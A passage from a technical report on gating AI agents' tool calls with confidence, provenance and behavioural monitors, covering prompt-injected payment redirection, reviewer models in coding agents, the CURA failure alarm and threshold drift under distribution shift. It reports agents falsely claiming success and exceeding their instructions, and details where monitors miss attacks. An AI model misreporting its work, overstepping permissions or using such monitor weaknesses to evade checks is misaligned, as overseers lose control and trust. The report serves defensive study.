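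As a simple example, suppose similarity is 1 if a value appears in a text and 0 if it doesn't, and the rescaling turns a difference of −1 into 0 and a difference of 1 into 1. If the user writes "pay the attached invoice to account 2210", 2210 appears in both her request and the invoice, so its influence is 0.5. The attacker's number, 7731, appears only in the invoice, so its influence is 1.

If she only writes "pay the attached invoice", both account numbers get 1, and so does the amount. The score doesn't distinguish the supplier's real account from the attacker's because it measures where a value seems to come from, and both come from the invoice. The meaning of a high influence then depends on the argument. An invoice may reasonably determine the amount of a payment but should not determine who receives it, so Rahman and colleagues use separate thresholds for different types of argument.

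The influence score doesn't measure uncertainty, because its formula doesn't use the model's probabilities. The influence of 7731 is the same whether the agent wrote it with a probability of 0.999 or 0.5. Conversely, if a user asks the agent to pay "Miller" and two suppliers have that name, the agent should be uncertain even though no outsider has influenced the call. A gate could usefully check both influence and uncertainty. The word "influence" slightly overstates what the formula measures, because two texts can be similar without one having caused the other.

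The score is a fairly weak detector. In tests with six models, its AUROC was 0.71 for separating tampered from untampered values in fields such as recipients and payment accounts. Overlap scores like this one depend heavily on attackers' values appearing word for word. In one test with a related score, removing the attacker's exact text lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

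Strict thresholds can make up for a weak detector. In replays of recorded runs, Rahman and colleagues' gate cut the share of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero, but it also changed or blocked 30.6% of the untampered values. The gate protects only the values of arguments, not the choice of tool or the actions an agent leaves out. The score also does not measure authority. If a user names a branch that she has no right to delete, her own request lowers the influence score for that name.

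Rahman and colleagues discuss alternatives, such as FIDES and CaMeL, that apply fixed rules instead of estimating provenance from similarity. FIDES applies its rules after labeling each value as trustworthy or not, and CaMeL does so after isolating high-risk calls from untrusted text. These systems give stronger guarantees, but an operator can't tune them to accept a small, stated rate of violations in return for more completed tasks.

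### Adding a risk score

Another approach combines uncertainty with a risk rating of the resources an agent requests. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025) proposed it in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* for tasks without written access rules. Under task-based access control (TBAC), an agent gets the permissions it needs for one task and loses them when the task ends.

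In their design, the agent describes its goal to a second language model, the judge. The judge then:

1. writes a policy, which is a list of tools and of what the agent may do with each (read, write or execute);
2. computes a risk score for the whole task from ratings that the company has given each tool, for instance by taking the highest;
3. estimates how uncertain it is about its own policy, from 0 to 1.

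The system sends the request to a security officer if the risk is above one threshold or the uncertainty is above another. Otherwise, it approves the request and issues a digital token with the permissions.

The paper illustrates this with two scenarios, using thresholds of 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a hacked database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5, restoring the backup has a risk of 7, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, so the request goes to a person. In the second, a business agent wants to read new sales leads (risk 3) and post a count of them to a chat channel (risk 2). The judge's uncertainty is 0.10, and the system approves the request. Fleming and colleagues assumed all these numbers and ran no experiment. They left for future work the calibration of the judge's uncertainty and defences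 against attackers who may try to manipulate such scores.

Combining the thresholds with "or" is sensible, because confidence can then never outweigh a high risk. But taking the highest rating misses risks that come from combining tools. For example, the business agent's permissions to read leads and post messages would together let it post the customers' names to the channel. The uncertainty measure also covers only the policy, not each call the agent later makes with its token. The paper lists several ways to measure uncertainty, such as disagreement among judges, but its workflow has the judge reflect on how complex and new the request is. This is a form of stated confidence, so it has the problems described earlier.

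### Rules first, or confidence first

The deeper problem with this design is that its approval rule has no separate term for permission. If risk and uncertainty are both low, the system grants access that no person or prior rule has allowed. If the shop gives its payment function a risk of 6, a judge with low uncertainty about a policy for paying invoices would create the permission to pay them.

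The alternative is to apply fixed rules first and let uncertainty only add restrictions:

- rules first: run the call if the rules permit it and its score clears the threshold
- confidence can grant: run the call if the rules permit it or its score clears the threshold

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, the shop's rules forbid 20 of them, and the agent is confident in 15 of those 20. If the system checks the rules first, none of the 20 run, however inaccurate the confidence score is. A score that is much too high then leaves the shop no worse off than it would be without an uncertainty gate. If confidence can grant permission, 15 of the forbidden calls run.

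If rules must come first, someone has to write them, and an agent with an unforeseen task has to stop and wait. Fleming and colleagues set out to solve this problem. A compromise would let a judge write policies for new tasks, but only within limits that an administrator sets and software enforces. Their design gives the judge security principles, such as a preference for read-only access, but only as text in its prompt. The software checks the syntax of the resulting policy.

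Some of the four calls get past simple rules. A rule that lets the agent pay invoices permits the redirected payment, but limiting payments to accounts in the supplier register stops it at any level of confidence. The wrong refund satisfies every rule unless the shop adds one that checks whether a charge has gone through, so an uncertainty score may still help there. Rules that match the text of a command can also have gaps. Anthropic warns that when its agent writes code that calls tools, it can run shell commands in forms that the user's rules don't match.

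### What deployed agents use

According to their developers' documentation, two widely used coding agents mostly follow the rules-first order. Neither set of documentation lists the agent's confidence as a factor in permission decisions.

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require the software to ask the user. Anthropic states that deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply in auto mode. The software around the model enforces the rules, so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the rules allow. Most read-only actions and edits in the project folder then run without review. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which bases its verdict on what the user authorised and what the action would do. If it returns no verdict, the software denies the action.

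The reviewing model interprets approval narrowly. According to Anthropic, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the history of shared code) doesn't clear a block, because the user has to name the specific branch. In tests, an earlier version of the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent.

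OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. By default, it has no network access and can usually change files only in its workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. To go beyond these limits, it must ask either the user or a second agent for approval, depending on the settings. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls using the second agent "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That agent can approve an action outside the sandbox only where a person could have approved it.

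The reviewer described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI, it can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of the actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by certain kinds of hidden instruction.

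In customer service, the setting closest to the refund shop, Microsoft offers an agent that can either draft a resolution for a representative to approve or resolve the case without a representative. An administrator chooses which it does.

Two other products do use confidence. One is Devin, Cognition's coding agent, which rates its confidence as green, yellow or red. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that Devin would wait for approval if it was unsure of its plan and otherwise go ahead. The company reported that work rated green was twice as likely as work rated red to end in an accepted code change. In Cognition's later documentation, *Interactive Planning*, Devin by default waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds, with no mention of confidence. Cognition says a team can still set up its ticket system so that a green rating starts the work. High confidence then lets Devin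 begin without a person's approval, though the documentation doesn't describe it as expanding what Devin may access.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, has the feature closest to the gate in this report. Its automations sort issues (bug reports and requests) by adding labels, assigning people or closing them, and the agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes four settings, from holding every change for review to applying nearly all of them. The default applies only high-confidence changes. The feature is still in preview and doesn't cover code changes.

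GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to edit issues can skip the review and apply a change directly, so GitHub tells users to use permissions to control what an agent may do. In one supported set-up, the confidence rating is also optional by default, and a team that wants one on every change has to turn on a setting that makes the workflow fail when the rating is missing.

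## From one call to a whole task

The gates described so far decide on one call or one change at a time, but a customer cares whether the shop resolves her whole case. Suppose that takes twenty steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the whole case goes right 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time. If all twenty steps fail on the same occasions, for example whenever the order database is down, it goes right 99% of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, it goes right 80% of the time. A score of 0.99 for every step is perfectly calibrated in all three scenarios, so step scores alone aren't enough to calculate the chance that the whole task succeeds.

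### How errors at different steps combine

Lin and colleagues show how far the product of step scores can be from the task's actual success rate. In their example, two steps depend on the same coin flip and each succeeds half the time, so multiplying their scores gives 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails.

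For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both go right is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With two steps that are each 90% reliable, this gives 81% if they are independent, 85.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 90% if they always fail together.

In longer runs, the correlations between pairs of steps are not enough. The exact chance of success is q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, where q_k is the chance that step k goes right given that every earlier step did. The usual shortcut multiplies the overall success rates p_k instead. The two differ at step k by

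q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R) / R)

Here R is the chance that all the steps before k succeeded, and ρ_k is the correlation between their all succeeding and success at step k. The last factor is 1/3 when R is 90% and 3 when R is 10%, so the same correlation matters nine times as much late in a difficult run as it does when R is still 90%. Adding up these differences gives a limit on the shortcut's total error, but the limit is of little use for long runs. In a typical twenty-step case, it exceeds 100 percentage points once the correlations reach about 0.13.

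Multiplying step scores to estimate a task's chance of success is subject to two opposing errors. One mistake tends to lead to others, so errors are positively correlated and the estimate is too low. Overconfident step scores make it too high. If each of the twenty steps is 97% reliable and errors are independent, the task has a 54% chance of success, but step scores of 0.99 multiply to 82%. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect on short chains of questions. On long runs of ALFWorld, a household text game, the correlation was positive for both models they tested, and multiplying the true step success rates gave too low an estimate beyond the first few steps.

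All of this assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step. An agent that mistypes an order number, gets an error and tries again has failed a step but may still complete the task. We could instead count a step as right if the task can still succeed after it. The multiplication then works by definition, but labelling a step requires judging whether the whole task can still succeed, which is the original problem.

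### Checking an estimate while the agent works

The alternative is to estimate the chance of overall success directly and update it during the run. To test such estimates, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It pairs the estimate at several checkpoints in each run with the run's final outcome, groups the pairs by estimate, and averages the gap between estimated and actual success rates across groups. This is the ordinary calibration error, except that each run contributes several estimates that share an outcome. Those estimates are not independent, so confidence intervals have to come from resampling whole runs.

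They computed it for four models on question answering and ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per run. In these tests, an agent's stated chance of success did not consistently beat a formula that used only the step number. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each.

| Estimate of overall success | TC-ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
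|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.251 |
| Stated, then rescaled to match outcomes | 0.028 | 0.59 | 0.229 |
| Product of stated step confidences | 0.084 | 0.63 | 0.226 |
| Step number alone | 0.046 | 0.56 | 0.228 |

The agent's raw estimates were no better than always answering "50%", which would get a Brier score of 0.25. The comparison with the step number puts the raw estimates at a slight disadvantage, because the step-number formula was fitted to labelled runs. The rescaled estimates were also fitted to labelled runs, and they scored about the same as the formula.

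The calibration error of 0.125 also combines two larger errors that partly cancel. At the first step, the agent stated an average chance of success of about 49%, and 66% of the runs succeeded. At the sixth step, it stated about 45%, but only 13% of the runs that got that far succeeded. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, so the size of the error there is uncertain, but the shift from underconfidence to overconfidence appeared in all 5,000 resamples.

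Rescaling all the estimates together hides this problem without fixing it. The pooled error fell to 0.028, but the error at the worst step with enough data was still 0.26. A shop that checks its agent's estimates should look at each stage of a conversation separately and note whether the estimates are too high or too low. The late stages have the least data, yet a struggling agent most needs attention there.

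Runs that ended after exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time, so a formula that uses a run's final length has an AUROC of 0.645. A gate can't use this formula because the final length isn't available while the agent is still working.

### Token scores over a whole run

Token log-probabilities raise a similar problem, since someone has to decide how to combine the scores from different turns. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested this with five models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and three kinds of customer-service conversation in tau2-bench. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom cases, averaging a token score over the turns gave an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting task success. The first turn's score alone gave 0.23, so more confident runs failed more often. For GPT-4o-mini, the score of the lowest-scoring turn predicted success well in retail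 (0.72) but was misleading in telecom (0.24). Of 240 combinations of model, task set and method, 91 scored below 0.5. Many of these are noise, because the task sets are small, but for 21 of them the whole confidence interval was below 0.5.

Running the whole task three more times and comparing the actions was often a better predictor, as was asking the model to review its finished run. Neither is much use for deciding whether to allow a pending call. The test closest to that use kept the airline conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed runs and did not test whether acting on a score during a run improves the outcome.

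### An alarm built from behaviour

Kumar and colleagues, whose desktop agent claimed success in most of its failed tasks, built a monitor that ignores the agent's confidence and looks at how it behaves. The monitor, CURA, uses only what the surrounding software already records. At each step it computes six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contained phrases such as "different approach" or "going in circles"
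- how unusual the step's duration, length of output and effect on the screen were, compared with successful runs
- how far the next screenshot was from what a simple model trained on successful runs predicted
- the number of tokens the agent wrote
- how the agent's visits were spread over different screens
- how new the current screen was, which counts against an alarm

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to get a risk score S for the step. One odd step means little, so it accumulates the scores with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s for detecting when a process has changed:

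W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total W reaches a threshold, which was about 17 in the main test. A step with a risk score of 2.5 adds 2 to the total, so nine of them in a row trigger the alarm. A step with a score of 5 adds 4.5, and nine steps with a score of zero cancel that increase. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low-risk steps at the start doesn't delay a later alarm.

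On 361 tasks, the alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs (42.3%) and in 19 of the 290 successful ones (6.6%), so about three in five alarms came from failed runs. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on these same successful runs. When they repeated the test with separate runs, the monitor caught 41% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, close to the first result.

The median alarm in a failed run came 31 steps before the end, which leaves plenty of time to step in. But half of all failed runs lasted no more than 23 steps, so the monitor mostly catches failures in long runs.

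That makes length the obvious alternative signal. The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms: one applies CUSUM to the number of tokens alone, and the other goes off at a fixed step. The researchers chose all the thresholds by the same procedure, on the same successful runs.

| Limit on false alarms | Failures caught by CURA | By token count | By step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 27% | 18% (alarm at step 74) |
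| 10% | 42% | 34% | 34% (alarm at step 40) |
| 20% | 61% | 38% | 47% (alarm at step 26) |

At the 10% limit, CURA caught six more failures out of 71 than a rule that checks on the agent at step 40. When measured after the run, the total token count had an AUROC of 0.80 and CURA's combined score had 0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. CURA's advantage is clearer at the looser limit, but an operator should try the simpler step-40 rule first.

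Log-probabilities did worse, and on these tasks they predicted failure only to the extent that they tracked length. The researchers also tested them on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker agent, whose token probabilities they could read in full. The best combination of log-probabilities separated the agent's true claims of completion from its false ones with an AUROC of only 0.687, and several behavioural signals did better. This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.76 for summed token scores on single function calls, because a run can fail even when each call is a likely continuation of what came before.

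Which signals to use depends on the agent. UI-TARS tends to fail by repeating itself. When Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the combined score for this agent, adding the screenshot signal lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.77.

### Failures that look like good work

CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% of those in the browser, and none of the five failures in the media player and word processor. The runs it missed typically ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident false claim of success.

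In one document-editing task, the agent made a plan based on wrong assumptions about style and carried it out correctly. The result would have scored 0.29. Given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and its behaviour in the two runs was indistinguishable. The shop's refund of a card authorisation is the same kind of error. The agent shows no sign of struggling, and the run ends long before step 40.

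Some of the risk can be detected before the agent acts. The effort spent checking whether a task was feasible predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69, or 0.74 with the planning stage included. As with the trained agent that learned which games it tends to lose, this signal mostly reflects how difficult the task is.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the agent. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 10% of successful runs, this saved 28% of the output tokens but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. Stopping a run that would have failed saves money and may prevent harm, but it can't raise the share of tasks solved, and each false alarm lowers that share.

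Kumar and colleagues also tested having a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, step in when the alarm went off. It read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then either wrote a short correction or made the agent start a new plan. They reran 70 of the failed tasks this way. The alarm went off in 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. They also reran the 46 successful tasks that would have triggered an alarm at this looser threshold, and eight of those failed. This raised the total from 290 to 305 solved tasks, or 84.5%.

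The gain is probably smaller than it looks. An agent that retries a failed task sometimes succeeds by luck, and the researchers say thirteen of the recoveries are consistent with this. They retried nearly every failure but only some of the successes, so luck had more chances to raise the total than to lower it. The experiment shows that the whole arrangement can work, but without a comparison group in which the stronger model stepped in at random moments, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alarm.

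*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested language-model critics that correct agents partway through a task. The corrections consistently worsened results for agents that already succeeded most of the time, and caused some agents' performance to collapse. They improved results for agents that usually failed, but only by about one to three percentage points, even with an idealised critic.

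Simple arithmetic explains how a good predictor can do harm. Let f be the share of flagged runs that would fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of the other flagged runs that it derails. The change in the success rate of flagged runs is

f × r − (1 − f) × d

which is positive only if f is above d / (r + d). Suppose a critic rescues 30% of failing runs and derails 10% of healthy ones. It then helps only where more than 25% of the runs would fail. If it corrects every run of an agent that fails 20% of the time, it rescues 6 runs in 100 and derails 8. A perfect predictor would avoid the 8 losses, but it would still gain only 6 points, because prediction doesn't make the critic any better at rescuing runs.

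When a support worker approves a held refund, the call goes ahead unchanged and the customer has only had to wait. A critic's comment, by contrast, stays in the agent's context and can send the agent off course even if its original plan was fine. The results for critics are therefore a warning about feeding corrections to an agent, and apply less to a person who can only approve or refuse a call.

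### Chance of failure or value of stepping in

Lin and colleagues argue that the quantity to estimate is the intervention advantage, a measure they take from other work published in 2026:

advantage = expected utility if someone steps in now − expected utility if the agent continues

Suppose a 200 dollar refund has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a worker could catch the error with a check that costs 4 dollars of their time. Checking before the refund goes out prevents an expected loss of 20 dollars, for a net gain of 16 dollars. An hour later, after the refund has gone out, the chance of an error is still 10%, but the shop can recover only a fifth of the money. The same check now saves an expected 4 dollars, which only covers its cost. A monitor based only on the chance of failure would treat both cases the same.

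Unlike checking a single call, monitoring a whole task also involves a tradeoff over timing. Waiting gives the gate more evidence about whether the agent is in trouble, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime. CURA raises an alarm only after several suspicious steps, which is reasonable when an agent is rearranging a spreadsheet but too slow when it is about to send money. The shop could keep CURA running in the background and also check every payment when the agent proposes it.

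The best way to step in may be to ask the customer a question, though this helps only if the request is ambiguous. In a method reviewed by Lin and colleagues, the agent chooses the question it expects to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants the most, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. If a customer's request could refer to any of four orders with equal probability, it leaves two bits of uncertainty. Asking for the order number removes both bits, while asking whether she bought the item this week removes one if two of the four orders are from this week.

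For a single irreversible call with a competent reviewer, the cost-based threshold is good enough. For a whole task, the shop should act on the expected benefit of stepping in. It can't observe the same run both with and without intervention, so to estimate that benefit it would have to step in on a random half of the flagged runs, leave the rest alone where that is safe, and compare the results. With 50 runs in each half, it could detect a gain of about 20 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, detecting a gain of 3 points, the most that critics achieved, would take more than 2,000 runs in each half.

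## How distribution shift changes what a threshold means

Suppose the shop chose its threshold of 0.98 in spring, after labelling some past calls and finding that those scoring 0.98 or more were nearly always right. In autumn the gate still uses 0.98, but the customers, the agent's model and the tools may all have changed. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which someone chose a threshold and those in which the gate uses it. It can multiply the error rate among executed calls even if the gate stays the same.

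### What can change

The mix of requests can change, for example if the shop starts selling to businesses. They place many similar orders a week, so the agent is more often unsure which order a refund is for. If calls with a given score are right as often for businesses as for private customers, the threshold is still in the right place, because the cost rule depends only on the error rate of calls at the threshold. But the average error rate among executed calls rises. Suppose executed calls that score below 0.99 are wrong 1.5% of the time and those above 0.99 are wrong 0.5% of the time. If 80% of private customers' executed calls score above 0.99, 0.7% of their executed calls are wrong. If only 20% of businesses' executed calls do, the figure is 1.3%. The shop can detect this change because scores fall and reviewers get busier.

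In an attack wave, the share of calls that are wrong changes. Suppose fraudsters start claiming refunds they are not owed, and wrong calls go from 5% to 20% of everything the agent proposes. Assume that right calls still score the way right calls did, and wrong calls the way wrong calls did. Bayes' rule then gives the new meaning of a score:

new odds of error at a score = old odds at that score × (new overall odds of error / old overall odds)

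At a score where 2% of calls used to be wrong, the odds of an error were 1 to 49. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 20%, which multiplies the overall odds by 4.75, from 1/19 to 1/4. The odds at this score become 4.75 to 49, so about 9% of these calls are now wrong. The AUROC doesn't change, because it measures how well the score separates right calls from wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

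The same arithmetic applies to the gate of Rahman and colleagues, which stops argument values that seem to come from untrusted text. Its error rate, the share of all values that are tampered with and still allowed, equals the share that attackers tamper with multiplied by the share of tampered values that get past the gate. If 5% of tampered values get through, the error rate is 0.05% when attackers tamper with 1% of values and 2% when they tamper with 40%. An operator can avoid this dependence by choosing the threshold using only tampered values, which limits the share of attacks that succeed however many there are. But attackers also change their methods. In the paper's tests, 10% of tampered values got past a fixed threshold when the attack was of a known type, and 21% to 44% did when it was new.

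A model or tool update can change how likely a call with a given score is to be right. For example, if the order database runs an hour behind after an update, a call in a conversation that looks the same gets the same score as before but is less likely to be right.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its gate for phone agents gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score and runs the action if the score is at or below a threshold, so a higher threshold here is more permissive. One component freezes the user's original request and treats all text on the screen as untrusted. At a threshold of 0.7, the agent carried out a harmful action on 1.3% of steps with this component on and 5.6% with it off. Keeping the rate under 5% required a threshold of 0.378 with the component off, compared with 0.952 with it on. A team that removed such a component in a routine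 update and kept its old threshold could therefore let through several times as many harmful actions.

These categories partly depend on what the operator looks at. A new, more error-prone type of call looks like a change in the error rate at a given score if she only looks at scores, but like a change in the mix of calls if she splits them by function.

### A tripled error rate with the same scores

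Suppose calls above the shop's threshold are wrong 2% of the time. The shop then connects a second payment provider, and the new refund tool soon supplies half of the calls above the threshold. At the same scores, its calls are wrong 10% of the time. The error rate among executed calls becomes

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

Coverage, the average score and the distribution of scores can all stay the same, so a dashboard that tracks them shows no change. If the gate runs half of all proposed calls, the wrong-execution rate has risen from 1% to 3%. Each executed call from the new tool has an expected loss of 20 dollars, while a check would have cost 4 dollars.

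Even if the shop knew about the 6%, the figure would be a poor guide because it is too high for the old tool and too low for the new one. A stricter threshold for both would hold back many good calls to the old tool. The function name is more useful because it is part of every call, and a log that records it shows that half of the executed calls go to a tool for which the shop has no labels. That is reason enough to send the new tool's calls to a person until the shop has labels for it.

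### Ranking can survive when calibration does not

A model update might raise every score slightly, so that calls that used to score 0.95 now score 0.98. The order of the calls and the AUROC stay the same, but the gate now runs calls it used to stop. Using a few hundred new labels to choose a higher threshold can fix this. If the update scrambles the order, no threshold will work. Most transfer tests report the AUROC, which detects only the second problem.

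The best transfer result for surrogate scores comes from Zhao and colleagues, who fitted a calibrator on their other datasets and applied it, unchanged, to the hard coding problems of LiveCodeBench. The AUROC was 0.836, which is 0.22 higher than for the agent's own stated confidence and about the same as in the direct test. The surrogate therefore doesn't need labels for this kind of code to judge it. But AUROC measures only ranking, so the result gives no reason to think that a transferred score of 0.98 means a 98% chance of being correct.

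The surrogate's ranking also held up reasonably well when the agent changed. On one set of Berkeley tasks, the same scorer's verdict had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 for each of five agents. Replacing the scorer with a model from another developer changed these figures by about 0.02. A team that switches agents can probably keep its surrogate but should set a new threshold.

Distribution shift can also make a score rank calls incorrectly. On some tasks a high teacher-forcing score indicates a wrong call, so Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that the score has the same direction on another kind of task. A gate that reads the score in the wrong direction is worse than one with no signal, because it runs the bad calls first.

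For measures taken from the model's internal states, the most direct test on unseen tools comes from Subramani and colleagues. They trained MICE, which tracks how a call takes shape across the model's layers, 50 times. Each time they left out one of the 50 functions in their data and then tested on that function alone. For the random-forest version, the calibration error rose by half or more:

| Agent | Function in the training data | Function left out |
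|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.041 | 0.061 |

The logistic-regression version hardly changed, with a rise of at most 0.007. It gets most of its information from token confidence, which may be why it transfers better. Both versions lost their advantage over rescaled token confidence.

This was a fairly easy test. The held-out function came from the same synthetic collection as the other 49, and the agent still saw eight worked examples chosen for their similarity to each request, so the function was new only to the estimator. The shop's second payment provider would be new to both the agent and the estimator. The comparison was also slightly unfair to MICE, because the rescaled token confidence had been fitted on data that included the function. Yeats and colleagues' probes often still worked on kinds of error missing from their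 training data, but those errors came from the same benchmark as the training data.

Stated confidence needs no training, but how well it ranks calls still varies a lot with the task. Zhao and colleagues tested one commercial agent and found AUROCs of 0.79 on app-control programs, 0.70 on ordinary Berkeley tasks, 0.62 on nested calls, 0.58 on requests that need several calls at once, and 0.53 when the customer had left out a required argument. An operator who tested the signal only on app-control programs would overestimate it for requests with missing arguments, where it is nearly worthless.

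A confidence signal's calibration can get worse when the task or prompt changes. Wang and colleagues' mathematics model was much worse calibrated on science questions than on mathematics. A new prompt can also disrupt calibration on the same task. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's stated confidence in good and bad patches alike, so a threshold chosen under the old prompt would reject patches it used to accept. Calibration can also drift within a single run, as Lin and colleagues found when overconfidence appeared only late in the run.

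### What happened to frozen thresholds

Few researchers have kept a threshold for tool calls unchanged and measured its error rate under new conditions. Rahman and colleagues did, but their score measures how much untrusted text influences a value, not how uncertain the model is. Their results are therefore better evidence about thresholds in general than about the signals above.

The first test applied thresholds selected on one set of recorded runs to eight conditions with a different model or a different attack. Each condition had between 725 and 1,346 argument values. The limit was that at most 2% of the values that set a recipient, an account or a similar target could be both tampered with and allowed. The second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents face attacks in banking, travel, office and chat settings. Thresholds were selected on three of the settings and tested on the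 fourth, which had different tools. With six models, this made 24 combinations of model and test setting.

The table compares a single threshold for all arguments with a separate threshold for each type of argument. A "fixed" threshold is a plain cutoff, and a "conformal" threshold comes from a statistical procedure that adds a margin to account for the limited number of labels.

| Frozen threshold | New model or attack: conditions within the limit | Worst error rate | New tools: combinations within the limit | Worst error rate |
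|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, fixed | 66% | 2.9% | 14 of 24 | 5.8% |
| Single, conformal | 58% | 5.2% | 12 of 24 | 5.0% |
| One per type, fixed | 100% | 0% | 19 of 24 | 3.8% |
| One per type, conformal | 100% | 0% | 24 of 24 | 1.5% |

Most of the robustness came from having a separate threshold for each type of argument. With a new model or attack, plain cutoffs set this way did exactly as well as the conformal ones. The conformal procedure made a difference only with new tools. This supports giving each of the shop's functions its own threshold, or at least each group of functions with similar risks.

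The perfect scores are also largely due to strict thresholds. With an error rate of zero and a limit of 2%, errors could increase under worse conditions without exceeding the limit. The drawback for the shop is that, in the test with new tools, the conformal thresholds changed or blocked 42% of the untampered values, compared with 9% for the single fixed threshold. When Rahman and colleagues selected the per-type conformal thresholds again on data from the new conditions, the new thresholds met the limit slightly less often, in 97.5% of cases. This is probably because the old thresholds were stricter than necessary and the new ones allowed error rates closer to the limit.

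Someone also has to decide which of a new tool's arguments name a recipient and which are only content. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the arguments, the error rate for targets rose to 1.9%, and with 30% mislabelled it was 4.5%.

The single fixed threshold failed when the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text. It let through 4.8% of tampered values on average and up to 60% in the worst case. Under this shift, the score ranked values worse than guessing, so the gate could meet its limit only by allowing very little. A newly selected threshold brought the rate back under 0.1%, but it changed or blocked 84% of the untampered values.

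### Why this is compliance and not a certificate

Rahman and colleagues call the results for frozen thresholds "empirical budget compliance" and keep the word "certificate" for cases where the test data are exchangeable with the data used to select the threshold, meaning that reordering the old and new calls would not change their joint distribution. A certificate relies on this assumption to extend an error rate from labelled calls to future ones. Without it, a result of eight out of eight applies only to those eight conditions. They are not a random sample of the shifts a shop might meet, but even if they were, the result would be compatible at the usual 95% level with failure in up to 31% of those shifts.

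There is a general bound for shifted data, but it is rarely of much use:

error rate under the new conditions ≤ old limit + distance between old and new conditions

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With a limit of 2% and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 12%.

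The operator also has to know the distance, and measuring it requires labels because it includes changes in which calls are wrong. In the example of the new payment provider, the error rate has tripled even though the distance between the old and new scores is zero. Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from newly scored runs and selecting a new threshold when the distance nears the point where the old threshold fails. In one of their tests, that point was about 0.41 for fixed per-type thresholds. But in the same test, the correlation between the measured distance and the error rate was only 0.10 for these thresholds and 0.19 for the single threshold, so an alarm based on the distance would often go off for harmless shifts and miss harmful ones.

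### Repairing a threshold

The most dependable remedy is to label calls from the new conditions and use them to select the threshold again, which papers usually call recalibration. This works for any kind of shift, as long as later calls resemble the newly labelled ones. This assumption fails if conditions are still changing or if an attacker reacts to the new threshold.

The main weakness of setting a new threshold from newly labelled calls is delay. If the shop needs 400 labels and its workers can label 20 executed calls a day, the new threshold will take 20 days. If the gate lets through 500 calls a day and 6% are wrong, the agent will have made 600 wrong calls by then. It is safer to tighten the gate as soon as something changes and relax it as the labels come in.

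Weighting is faster because it reuses the old labels. Feng and colleagues give each labelled action a weight that depends on the app it took place in:

weight = the app's share of new activity / its share of the labelled data

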